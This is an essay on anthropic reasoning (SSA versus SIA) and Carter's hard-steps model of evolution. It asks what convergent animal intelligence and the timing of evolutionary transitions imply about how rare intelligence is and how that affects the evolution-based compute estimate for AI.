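Shulman uses an analogy to make SIA more intuitive. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if heads and a hundred if tails. If your phone rings, tails is far more likely. Under SIA, existing is something like getting the call. A critic can answer that the directory lists real people who might not have been called, whereas there is no such group of people from which those who exist are chosen.

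### Why clever animals are better evidence than people

Under SSA, if your reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, your existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. All members of the class come from planets where it evolved, whether such planets are common or extremely rare.

Other features of Earth can still be informative. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The reasoning is the same as for the room numbers, since an observer picked at random would probably not find echolocation on their planet if it were rare.

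Observers could exist without clever crows and octopuses, just as they could exist without echolocation. A civilisation's ancestors must have acquired complex brains at least once, but people could have evolved on a planet where every animal outside their own line of descent was as simple as a sea urchin. Under SSA, origins outside the human line are therefore free of the bias, which is why the earlier calculations excluded the human line.

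### Three hypotheses

Suppose that twenty lineages outside the human line could have evolved flexible cognition, and that three hypotheses seem equally likely before we look at any animals:

- **Easy:** each lineage that starts with an early nervous system has a chance of 0.1.
- **Hard:** each lineage has a chance of only 10^-6.
- **Lucky ancestor:** each lineage has a chance of 0.1, but only if it descends from an ancestor with some rare and fortunate feature. Without that feature, no lineage succeeds, including the one that leads to observers.

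The numbers are illustrative. If each of twenty lineages succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19. This is about 0.61 under the easy hypothesis and 2×10^-10 under the hard one. It is also 0.61 under the lucky-ancestor hypothesis, because observers can exist only on planets where the lucky ancestor lived, and every lineage on those planets has a 0.1 chance of succeeding.

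If at least two lineages succeed, as birds and octopuses seem to have done, the probability of the hard hypothesis falls from one in three to about one in six billion. The other two hypotheses end up at almost exactly 50% each. This doesn't depend much on counting both lineages, because if only one qualified, the result would still be about 44,000 times more likely under the easy hypothesis than under the hard one.

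But no number of extra origins could distinguish the easy hypothesis from the lucky ancestor, because any given number of successes is equally likely under both. Someone who initially thought the lucky ancestor ten times less likely than the easy hypothesis should still think so after learning of the extra origins.

The octopus limits how recently the luck could have occurred. Suppose the lucky feature was the vertebrate pallium, ten of the twenty lineages were invertebrates, and each of those ten had only a 10^-6 chance of succeeding without it. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 10^-5, compared with 0.65 if each had a chance of 0.1. The octopus is therefore strong evidence against luck that helped only vertebrates. Any great luck it shares with us probably came before our lineages split.

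### Where luck could still be hidden

Neurons are an obvious candidate for the lucky feature, because every intelligent animal has them and they may have evolved only once. The feature could also have been much less conspicuous, such as an obscure gene or mechanism in these animals' common ancestor that made intelligence possible long before it had any visible effect. Shulman and Bostrom point out that separately evolved eyes all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the same ancestor already had. Counting separate kinds of eye would show how easily eyes evolve in animals with opsins, but not how hard opsins were to evolve.

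All these lineages also evolved on the same planet, so comparing them cannot reveal whether the laws of physics, the layout of the Solar System or Earth's geology were unusually favourable to intelligence.

Luck of this kind would hinder anyone trying to repeat evolution from the beginning, but it may matter much less to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom think that favourable geology or a lack of meteor impacts would probably not correspond to any serious problem in designing AI. They take hidden difficulty in early neurons somewhat more seriously, because models that predict how neurons behave might still leave out something subtle. Shulman notes in his slides that engineers already have computers and can dissect animal nervous systems. Even if a feature arises on only one planet in a billion, it is present in every living descendant of the animal that first had it. Engineers can copy it, but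 they have to recognise it first, and comparing intelligent animals won't help if all of them have it.

A later stroke of luck could also have helped several lineages at once. The mass extinction 66 million years ago killed the large dinosaurs, which may have let mammals and birds evolve larger brains. If so, apes and crows are not fully independent successes, because both depended on the same asteroid. In the online discussion *Was the K-T event a Great Filter?*, participants reply that such extinctions are too common for needing one to be a major obstacle. One estimates that they happen about once every 500 million years, which would give a typical planet with life several chances, and another points out that Earth has already had five great extinctions. This seems right, although only some extinctions may remove the animals that keep others from evolving larger brains. It is also unclear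 whether this extinction helped octopuses, which live in the sea.

### How SIA changes the answer

Unlike SSA, SIA can distinguish the easy hypothesis from the lucky-ancestor hypothesis, because the two imply different numbers of observers. Suppose that the lucky ancestor appears on one in a billion planets with early nervous systems, and that going from clever animals to people is equally hard under all three hypotheses. The lucky-ancestor hypothesis then implies a billionth as many civilisations as the easy one. The hard hypothesis implies 1/100,000 as many, because the civilisation's own ancestors also had a 10^-6 chance of evolving into clever animals, instead of 0.1.

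| Hypothesis | Civilisations, relative to the easy hypothesis | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | About 50% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 10^-5 | 2×10^-10 | 3×10^-15 |
| Lucky ancestor | 10^-9 | About 50% | 10^-9 |

Under SIA, our own existence provides most of the evidence. Before we consider other animals, it lowers the odds of the hard hypothesis by a factor of 100,000 and those of the lucky ancestor hypothesis by a factor of a billion. The animal evidence then counts further against the hard hypothesis, but still doesn't affect the lucky ancestor hypothesis.

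The effect is far larger in Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios. If only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence, SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. They calculate that someone who accepts SIA and has evidence favouring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

SIA doesn't favour easier evolution without limit, because it counts only observers who see what we see, and we see no aliens. If intelligence were extremely common, another species might have settled Earth before people evolved, and nobody would be in our position. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, estimates that a species expanding at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in around 10 million years. Easier evolution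 therefore makes observers like us more common only up to the point where other civilisations begin to settle planets before such observers can evolve there.

This limit disappears if something stops civilisations from spreading after they evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that SIA strongly favours such explanations, because they allow many civilisations to exist without meeting. Someone who initially gave only a 0.1% chance that space travel is impossible could end up nearly certain that some such barrier exists. Whether or not civilisations can spread, SIA rules out intelligence evolving on only one planet in 10^1000.

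### Objections to SIA

The most common objection to SIA is that it makes people far too confident. Bostrom illustrates this with a presumptuous philosopher, who must choose between two theories of the universe that fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will consider the first theory a trillion times more likely. He will keep believing it after almost any experiment that contradicts it, because he will think the experiment is more likely to be faulty than the second theory is to be true.

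Neal, a statistician, thinks this is much less absurd if the theories differ on how densely observers are spread through the universe than if they differ on its size. Whether intelligence evolves easily is a question about density, so his defence applies here. He uses a theory Marochnik proposed in 1983, that Earth-like planets form only in a small region of the galaxy. Suppose that the region contains a tenth of the stars, and that the theory initially seems as likely as a rival theory that such planets form everywhere.

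SIA lowers the odds on Marochnik's theory to 1 to 10, because the theory implies a tenth as many observers as its rival. Astronomers then discover that the Sun is in the special region. This was certain under Marochnik's theory and had a one in ten chance under the rival, so the odds return to 1 to 1. Under SSA alone, with all intelligent observers as the reference class, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the discovery raises them to 10 to 1.

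To decide between these answers, Neal imagines beings made of plasma who live in every star, about a dozen in each, whichever theory is true. The beings in the Sun don't owe their existence to planets, so they can treat Earth as ordinary evidence. When they notice that the Sun has a planet with people on it, they lower the odds on Marochnik's theory to 1 to 10. When they then learn that the Sun is in the special region, they raise the odds back to 1 to 1. They agree with SIA at both stages. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't show whether that species lives only in acidic lakes.

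Supporters of SSA can also make the two groups agree by putting people and star-beings in the same reference class. But the star-beings must then favour Marochnik's theory before they have seen any planets, because the theory makes star-beings a larger share of all observers. That seems as presumptuous as anything SIA implies. Neal's argument is persuasive when the numbers of observers differ by a factor of ten, but he accepts that some people will still feel uneasy when the factor is a trillion.

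Infinite universes are a more serious problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that if we give any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes us certain that we live in one. In such a world, intelligence evolves infinitely many times even if it is extremely rare, so SIA can no longer favour easy evolution by counting civilisations. It needs a further rule, such as comparing the number of civilisations in a given volume of space. SSA needs such a rule too, but it doesn't make us certain that the universe is infinite.

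SIA may also imply that we live in a simulation. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more simulated people with our experiences than ever evolved. SIA would turn even a small suspicion that this had happened into near-certainty, and we could no longer assume that the old, apparently empty galaxy we observe is the basic reality. Shulman and Bostrom reason that SIA would then require civilisations to be common enough to claim a large share of the resources for running simulations, but would give little extra weight to their being any more common. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though still far more common than one planet in 10^1000.

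Ćirković examines several arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* and judges them flawed or at best inconclusive. Neal rejects SIA as a basic principle but thinks it gives the right answer in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. When she wakes, reasoning like SIA's gives heads a probability of one in three.

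Suppose each time Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that pays her $2 for tails and costs her $3 for heads. If she thinks heads has a probability of one half, she expects to lose 50 cents on each bet and will refuse. But if she always accepts, she gains $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average profit of 50 cents per experiment. This is a good reason to take the bet, but weaker evidence about what she should believe, because the bet is offered twice as often after tails.

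### Choosing a reference class

The main difficulty with SSA is that it doesn't specify a reference class, and the choice of class affects the answer. In God's Coin Toss, the class could consist only of people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms. Everyone in the class is then in your position whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 50% instead of rising to 99%.

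The same choice could make the evidence from animals irrelevant. If the class contains only observers who know about clever crows and octopuses, every member sees them under all three hypotheses, and the hard hypothesis keeps its original probability of one in three. The earlier calculation requires a wider class that includes civilisations on planets with no other clever animals. Shulman's class is all planets with civilisations.

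A wider reference class is better because any observation becomes uninformative if we restrict the class to people who have made it. A rule that allowed this restriction here would also prevent us from learning from experiments. Among classes wide enough to avoid this problem, the exact choice matters little as long as the members are observers at roughly our level, because the evidence counts against the hard hypothesis under all of them.

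Other conclusions depend more on the choice of reference class. SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument, which starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth person to be born. If the reference class is people, that position is much more likely if a few hundred billion people will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will, so humanity probably doesn't have long left. Including other intelligent species in the reference class changes the calculation. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing the initial probabilities in any statistical argument, where reasonable people can also differ. Neal objects that a choice of reference class, unlike an initial probability, doesn't express a belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect what we believe about matters of fact.

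### Using all the evidence instead

Neal would drop both rules. He proposes asking how probable each theory makes the existence of someone with exactly your memories. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning because it leaves out indexical information, which is information about your own place in the world, such as "I am in room 7".

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each participant sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that someone recorded that sequence, 20 participants become about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that someone with your hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding recorded it. Any given participant is very unlikely to match all of this, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional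 to the number of participants. This makes 20 participants 20 times as likely as one. A calculation based on the fact that you in particular were recruited gives the same answer.

Among the three hypotheses about evolution, Neal's method favors the easy one by the same margins as SIA, because someone with your memories, including everything you have read about octopuses, is more likely to exist if there are more planets where such a person could evolve. But the method needs no reference class, so it avoids some odd results. For example, if bacteria were intelligent, they would outnumber human observers on Earth by about 10^21 to one. SSA alone, with all intelligent observers in the reference class, would therefore treat your being human as overwhelming evidence that bacteria aren't intelligent. Under Neal's method it is no evidence either way, because whether bacteria are intelligent has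 no effect on whether someone with your memories exists.

The agreement with SIA holds only if the universe is small enough that your exact memories are unlikely to occur twice. In a much larger universe, somebody would almost certainly have them under every hypothesis. That removes the preference for infinitely many observers, but also the preference for easy evolution. The evidence from crows becomes useless too, since some civilisation somewhere would have clever neighbours by luck. Neal applies his solution to these puzzles only to smaller universes, partly because he distrusts thought experiments that make such extreme assumptions. This restriction is substantial because, as he also reports, most current theories of the universe favour an infinite one.

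### Thomas and the anthropic shadow

A related dispute concerns disasters that would have prevented us from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that such disasters can't appear in our past, so the historical record makes them look rarer than they are. They called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk.

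In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. If life survives a period, the chance that an eruption occurred in it is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1 in 11. Survivors would therefore tend to see eruptions in about an eleventh of past periods, and it looks as if they should multiply that frequency by 5.5 to get the true risk.

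Thomas replies that this ignores the evidence from survival. If eruptions really happened in half of all periods, life would almost certainly have ended long ago, so a long history is strong evidence that they are rare. The two effects cancel, so survivors who see eruptions in one-eleventh of a large number of periods should conclude that the true chance is about one in eleven.

To show that the shadow is irrelevant, Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and is safe from Earth's volcanoes. Both have studied the same records. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth. But what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and Jack and Jill have the same evidence about volcanoes, so if Jill can trust the record, Jack can too.

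Thomas writes about catastrophes, but the argument might extend to intelligence. Suppose Jill's people had watched Earth since life began and had seen humans evolve. They would have good evidence that human-level intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. If people on Earth have the same evidence, they can draw the same conclusion, and their own existence does tell them something about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

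But how much Jill learns depends on why she was watching Earth. Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None died of a heart attack before 100, but this shows almost nothing about the diet, because David chose them for having lived so long. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Similarly, Jill learns a lot if she watched Earth because it happened to be nearby, but very little if she picked it out of billions of planets because it had a civilisation.

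People on Earth did not choose their planet in either way, so it is unclear which Jill they resemble. They are like the neighbour under SIA and like the searcher under SSA. Thomas would side with the neighbour in the volcano case, because he thinks people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances, without first working out what they would believe if they didn't know who they were. He expects this view to be controversial. The dispute affects evidence from octopuses less, because even a Jill who had searched for a civilisation would not have chosen Earth for its octopuses.

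## What the timing of evolution says about difficult steps

When a change evolves several times independently, that is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, but some of the changes that led to people seem to have happened only once. All known life descends from one ancestor, and all eukaryotes, the organisms (including animals and plants) whose cells have nuclei, descend from a later one. Counting how often intelligence evolved in animals can't show whether the origin of life or of eukaryotes was a fluke, but the dates of those origins might, because luck affects how long evolution appears to take.

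### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence in the timing of human evolution. Earth was almost 5 billion years old when people appeared, which is about half the 10 billion years or so that physicists expected the Sun to burn hydrogen. The two figures could easily have differed by many orders of magnitude, because the first depends on how quickly life evolves and the second on nuclear reactions inside the Sun.

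Carter considered three possibilities for the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth, if the planet lasted long enough:

1. The average is much shorter than the star's lifetime. In that case we should expect to live on a much younger Earth, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay.
2. The average is close to the star's lifetime. This would be a coincidence, since the average could be almost anything.
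3. The average is much longer than the star's lifetime. Most planets then never have observers. The few that do must produce them before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, and will probably do so fairly late.

Carter chose the third, which implies that intelligent life is rare. His argument treats us as a random sample of observers, as SSA does, and it is much weaker under SIA.

Carter attributed the long average time intelligence takes to evolve to hard steps, which are evolutionary changes expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares them to throwing dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but would be a hard step if there were time for only a dozen.

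### Hanson's locks

If some steps were hard, the ones that took longest were not necessarily the hardest. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) shows why with an example. Suppose someone has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have between one and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Most people will run out of time. The table compares how long each lock takes on average with how long it takes the few people who open all five.

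| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time, but the last two take equally long even though one is ten times harder. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still take successful people only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average. A lock that usually takes far longer than an hour is about equally likely to open at any moment within the hour, so making it harder reduces how many people succeed but hardly changes when they open it.

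Inference's *A Lonely Universe* compares Earth's history to a crow that is 40 minutes into a 50-minute test, and treats the puzzles that take longest as the hardest. That assumption is reasonable for a crow picked at random, but not for one we hear about only because it finished. Earth is like the second crow, because we are here to study its history only because intelligence evolved on it.

The time left at the end also averages about the same as the time one hard lock takes. This is useful because astronomers can estimate how long Earth has left. The result assumes each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, but it does not require a single route. According to *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths, in which several possible changes compete to happen first.

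### How many hard steps there could have been

A step with an average waiting time τ, much longer than the available time T, has a chance of about T/τ of happening in that time. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

T^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and it appears because the steps must happen in the right order. Since the chance is proportional to T^n, doubling the time T multiplies the chance by 2^n.

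Planets that complete many hard steps therefore tend to finish near the end of their habitable period. If a planet completes all n hard steps, the last one comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through that period. The chance that such a planet finishes within the first fraction f of the period is f^n.

Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran out of hydrogen. On that assumption, people would have arrived about halfway through the habitable period, which suggests one or two hard steps. Later climate models predicted that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. The table uses a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain.

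| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2×10^-10 |

Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. He favoured five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars and travelled here. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) report in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that another researcher found that four steps fit best, while a third could not rule out twelve.

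The timing of evolution limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. A hundred hard steps are almost impossible, but there could have been a single step so unlikely that it happened only once in the observable universe. Shulman and Bostrom find the limit on the number of steps somewhat reassuring. If there were only a few hard steps, luck can't have sped up evolution throughout its history, and ordinary natural selection must account for most of the progress between them. The limit is stricter if some steps could happen in any order, or if evolution had to wait a fixed time between steps, for example while oxygen built up in the air.

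The model does not capture one kind of difficulty that matters for brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few of the early designs can ever be extended to human level. If the first design to appear takes over the available niches, most planets get stuck with one that can't be. On the few planets that start with a good design, evolution would follow a normal timetable, so the dates would not show how unlikely that start was.

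Disasters are another complication, because an extinction can undo a completed evolutionary step. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* finds that on successful planets this can make hard steps happen quickly or in clusters. Estimates that ignore disasters may therefore count too few steps. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of disaster, since longer gaps between disasters also give hard steps more time to happen.

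### Estimating how rare intelligence is

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many there were, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to work out the difficulty of particular steps. They considered up to four: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. In one version, they assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another billion years, and that life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago and sex appeared 1.2 billion years ago.

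Before using these dates, they assumed each step's average waiting time could be anything from about 10^-14 billion years (a few minutes, roughly the time bacteria take to divide) to 10^10 billion years. They treated every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times predicts the dates, counting only planets where all the steps happened in time.

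| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 10^-12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 10^-24 | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so the last row suggests that we are probably alone in it. The dates are strong evidence against very short waiting times, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take two billion. But they don't count against very long ones because, as the locks show, a step with an average wait of a trillion years would take about as long on a successful planet as one with an average wait of a trillion trillion.

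The extreme rarity therefore comes mostly from the range that the researchers chose at the start. They acknowledge this and calculate what range would reverse the result. The probability that more than a tenth of Earth-like planets complete all four steps reaches 50% only if the range excludes average waits longer than about 4 billion years for any step. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a change that needs an exact combination of parts can take almost any length of time. If each part can be in two states, the expected time for a random search doubles with every part added. This is a good reason to take long waits seriously, but it doesn't show that any of the four steps was a random search for an exact combination.

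Finding a second, independent origin of any step would change the result much more than a better date would. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be extraordinarily hard to evolve from single cells. But even if eukaryotes existed 3 billion years ago, the average wait for them to evolve could still be more than a trillion years. This weakens one objection in Stevenson and Barrs's *Re-evaluating the probability of the emergence of intelligence using suitable terrestrial data*, which cites recent work dating the origin of life to around 4.3 billion years ago and that of eukaryotes to 2.0 to 2.3 billion. These dates are not early enough to make much difference.

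The hard-steps model also applies to planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. With two hard steps, such a planet should be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence, and with four, more than a billion times as likely. Red dwarfs are also by far the most common stars, yet we orbit a different kind. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something must make red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for life than the Sun. If astronomers found that planets around red dwarfs were well suited to life, that would be strong evidence against the model.

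### Whether Earth had to be ready first

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) defend the possibility that intelligence evolved late because Earth became suitable for it late. This was the first possibility Carter dismissed, because he couldn't think of a reason why intelligence would have been delayed if it evolves easily. Geologists can think of several, and the most familiar is a lack of oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none for roughly the first half of the planet's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need more than half of today's level to live anywhere permanently, and open fires need about 88% of it. An industrial civilisation could therefore have existed only during the last 9% of Earth's history.

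Mills and colleagues examine the five steps that other researchers most often call hard: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of eukaryotes, of animals and of humans. These are on average 840 million years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept that this fits the hard-steps model. But they think the main reason for calling the steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and they offer three other explanations for that:

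- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestor of plants and most algae captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them.
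- **Competition.** The first lineage to make a change may occupy the niche and outcompete any newcomers before they have time to improve.
- **A changed environment.** A successful lineage can destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably needed air without oxygen in order to begin, and then filled the air with oxygen.

Given these explanations, the fact that a step happened only once is weaker evidence that it was unlikely. They don't show that any of the five steps was easy, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

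Carter had already considered the possibility that something outside biology delayed the rise of oxygen. If so, we should measure the time intelligence took to evolve from when the air became breathable, less than a billion years ago. With about a billion years left, we would be roughly halfway through the available time, which brings back his original estimate of one or two hard steps. Using Mills and colleagues' date of 400 million years ago lowers the estimate further. We would be only 29% of the way through a 1.4-billion-year period, and the chance of finishing that early is 29% with one hard step and 8% with two. This matters for AI because large, complex brains evolved mostly during those 400 million years.

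Carter preferred to think that oxygen rose because of hard biological steps, in which case the longer timescale would still apply. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. But they concede that if most planets never accumulate enough oxygen, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. This made intelligence look more common, but it still gave a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving on a given planet is below 10^-12. That result again depends on the wide range of waiting times they started with.

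In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each change might have waited for the right environment, but thinks this doesn't explain why the major changes are roughly evenly spaced, why the typical gap between them is similar to the time Earth has left, or why the universe looks empty. Hard steps would explain all three. Without them, some other obstacle would have to explain why the universe looks empty, such as a single early chance that most planets miss, or a barrier that stops civilisations from spreading.

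The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. The hard-steps model predicts that gaps will vary widely, so many different histories would fit it, and researchers have some freedom in choosing which changes to count. Carter, for example, assigned two hard steps to each of the two long eons of Earth's history and one to each of the two short ones, which made the spacing more even. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is better evidence that some obstacle exists, but it doesn't show that the obstacle is in our past.

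Mills and colleagues have a harder time explaining why Earth's age is similar to its remaining habitable time. Their account requires geology and early life to make the planet suitable for people in about the time the Sun takes to overheat it, which is also a coincidence. They suggest that other planets may become suitable much faster. Telescopes could eventually test this, because their model predicts that oxygen-rich air will be common on older Earth-like planets, but it should be rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

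### What luck would add to the evolution anchor

If only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation, a simple correction to the estimate of 10^41 FLOP is to assume 10^20 simulated Earths, which would take 10^61 FLOP. Ege Erdil, who estimated evolution's compute from sunlight, worried that this problem might make the evolution anchor worthless, but then calculated that one long search could need far less compute than many short ones.

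Hanson's lock example shows why. Someone with one hour has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening all five locks. If ten people have an hour each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If one person has ten hours, the chance is 2.9%, about 30 times as high for the same total hours. That person can build on each lock they open, while each of the ten people has to start from the first lock.

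If a search must complete n hard steps, making it k times as long multiplies its chance of success by about k^n, while running k separate searches multiplies the chance that at least one succeeds by at most k. A single search with a 10^-20 chance of success would have to be about 10^(20/n) times as long to be likely to succeed.

| Hard steps | How much longer the search must be | Corrected evolution anchor (FLOP) |
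|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 10^45 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Erdil used Hanson's estimate of about ten steps, so his correction was a factor of 100. But the date when people appeared is weak evidence for whether there were ten steps or one. Under the 5.5-billion-year timetable, if there are n steps, the probability that a successful planet finishes them when Earth did is proportional to n × 0.8^(n−1). This is 1 for one step, 2.0 for five and 1.3 for ten. The evidence favours five steps over one by a factor of only two, while the corrections for one and five differ by a factor of 10^16.

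The calculation also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. If ten steps are equally hard, the search must be about 210 times as long for an even chance of success, roughly double Erdil's figure. But the same 10^-20 probability could come from nine steps that each take ten habitable periods on average and one that takes about 25,000. The search would then have to be around 18,000 times as long, because once it is long enough to complete the easier steps, extra time helps only with the hardest one.

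The 10^-20 figure is uncertain too. It comes from Hanson's estimate that civilisations which spread visibly through space begin about a billion light years apart, and from Erdil's assumption that a region of that size contains 10^20 planets. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson puts the rate at roughly one per million galaxies. With 10^12 stars in each galaxy, that is one per 10^18 stars, which would reduce the ten-step correction from 100 to 63. The estimate also includes any obstacles that civilisations face after they evolve, so intelligence itself could be much more common. It could also be much rarer, since we would still see an empty sky if the true chance were 10^-100.

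Engineers might need neither the long search nor the many short ones. Suppose that ten steps each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given run. It would take about 10^20 separate runs for one to complete all ten. But if engineers could recognise when a run had completed a step, they could copy that run, which nature can't do with a planet, and start all the others from there. About 1,000 runs would then be enough. The difficult part is recognising a completed step, because an early step towards intelligence may bring no visible improvement.

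AI developers would also start partway through, since they don't have to repeat the origin of life or of eukaryotes, however lucky those were. Erdil's correction covers the whole history of life, whereas the 10^41 FLOP anchor covers only the 600 million years since neurons appeared. If there were ten equally hard steps and only one came after neurons, that step would take about 120 billion years on average. Repeating it by blind search would require roughly 2×10^43 FLOP, about twice Erdil's corrected total. If no hard step came after neurons, the anchor would need no correction for luck. Of the five steps that Mills and colleagues examine, only the origin of humans clearly came after neurons, so the correction depends largely on how hard it was for clever animals to evolve into people.

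## The step from clever animals to humans

Clever animals evolved in several lineages, but only one species writes, does mathematics and builds machines. Perhaps that only took a larger ape brain, in which case a machine that could match a crow would be close to general AI. Or perhaps human ancestors acquired an ability that other animals lack and that was very unlikely to evolve, in which case such a machine might still be far from general AI.

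### An enlarged primate brain

The human brain is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of our body mass, and three times as heavy as expected for a primate. Many researchers thought this explained human intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel disagrees in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), noting that capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their body size than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

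She thinks the number of neurons matters more, and primates can fit an unusually large number into a brain. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, but in primates it is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. At those rates, going from one billion neurons to a hundred billion would make a rodent's brain about 1,200 times as heavy, but a primate's only 100 to 120 times.

The human brain has about the mass expected of a primate brain with 86 billion neurons. The cortex makes up an ordinary share of that mass, about 75%, compared with 73% in chimpanzees and 74.5% in horses. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is roughly three times that of gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy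 shortage that still limits other apes, and Herculano-Houzel has proposed elsewhere that they did so by cooking their food.

One possible exception is the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which this region takes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. But when Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons in 2016, they found that the region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both people and other primates.

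These findings are good evidence that human ancestors didn't need a new kind of brain tissue or a new overall plan, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because a neuron count doesn't measure how the neurons are connected.

### Six million years

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step has happened since. In that model, each hard step before the last is equally likely to have fallen at any time in Earth's habitable past. If there were five steps, the chance that any of the other four fell within the last 6 million of 4.4 billion years is about 0.5%. Shulman thinks more than one hard step is unlikely even since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago. The same calculation gives 5% to 8% for that longer period.

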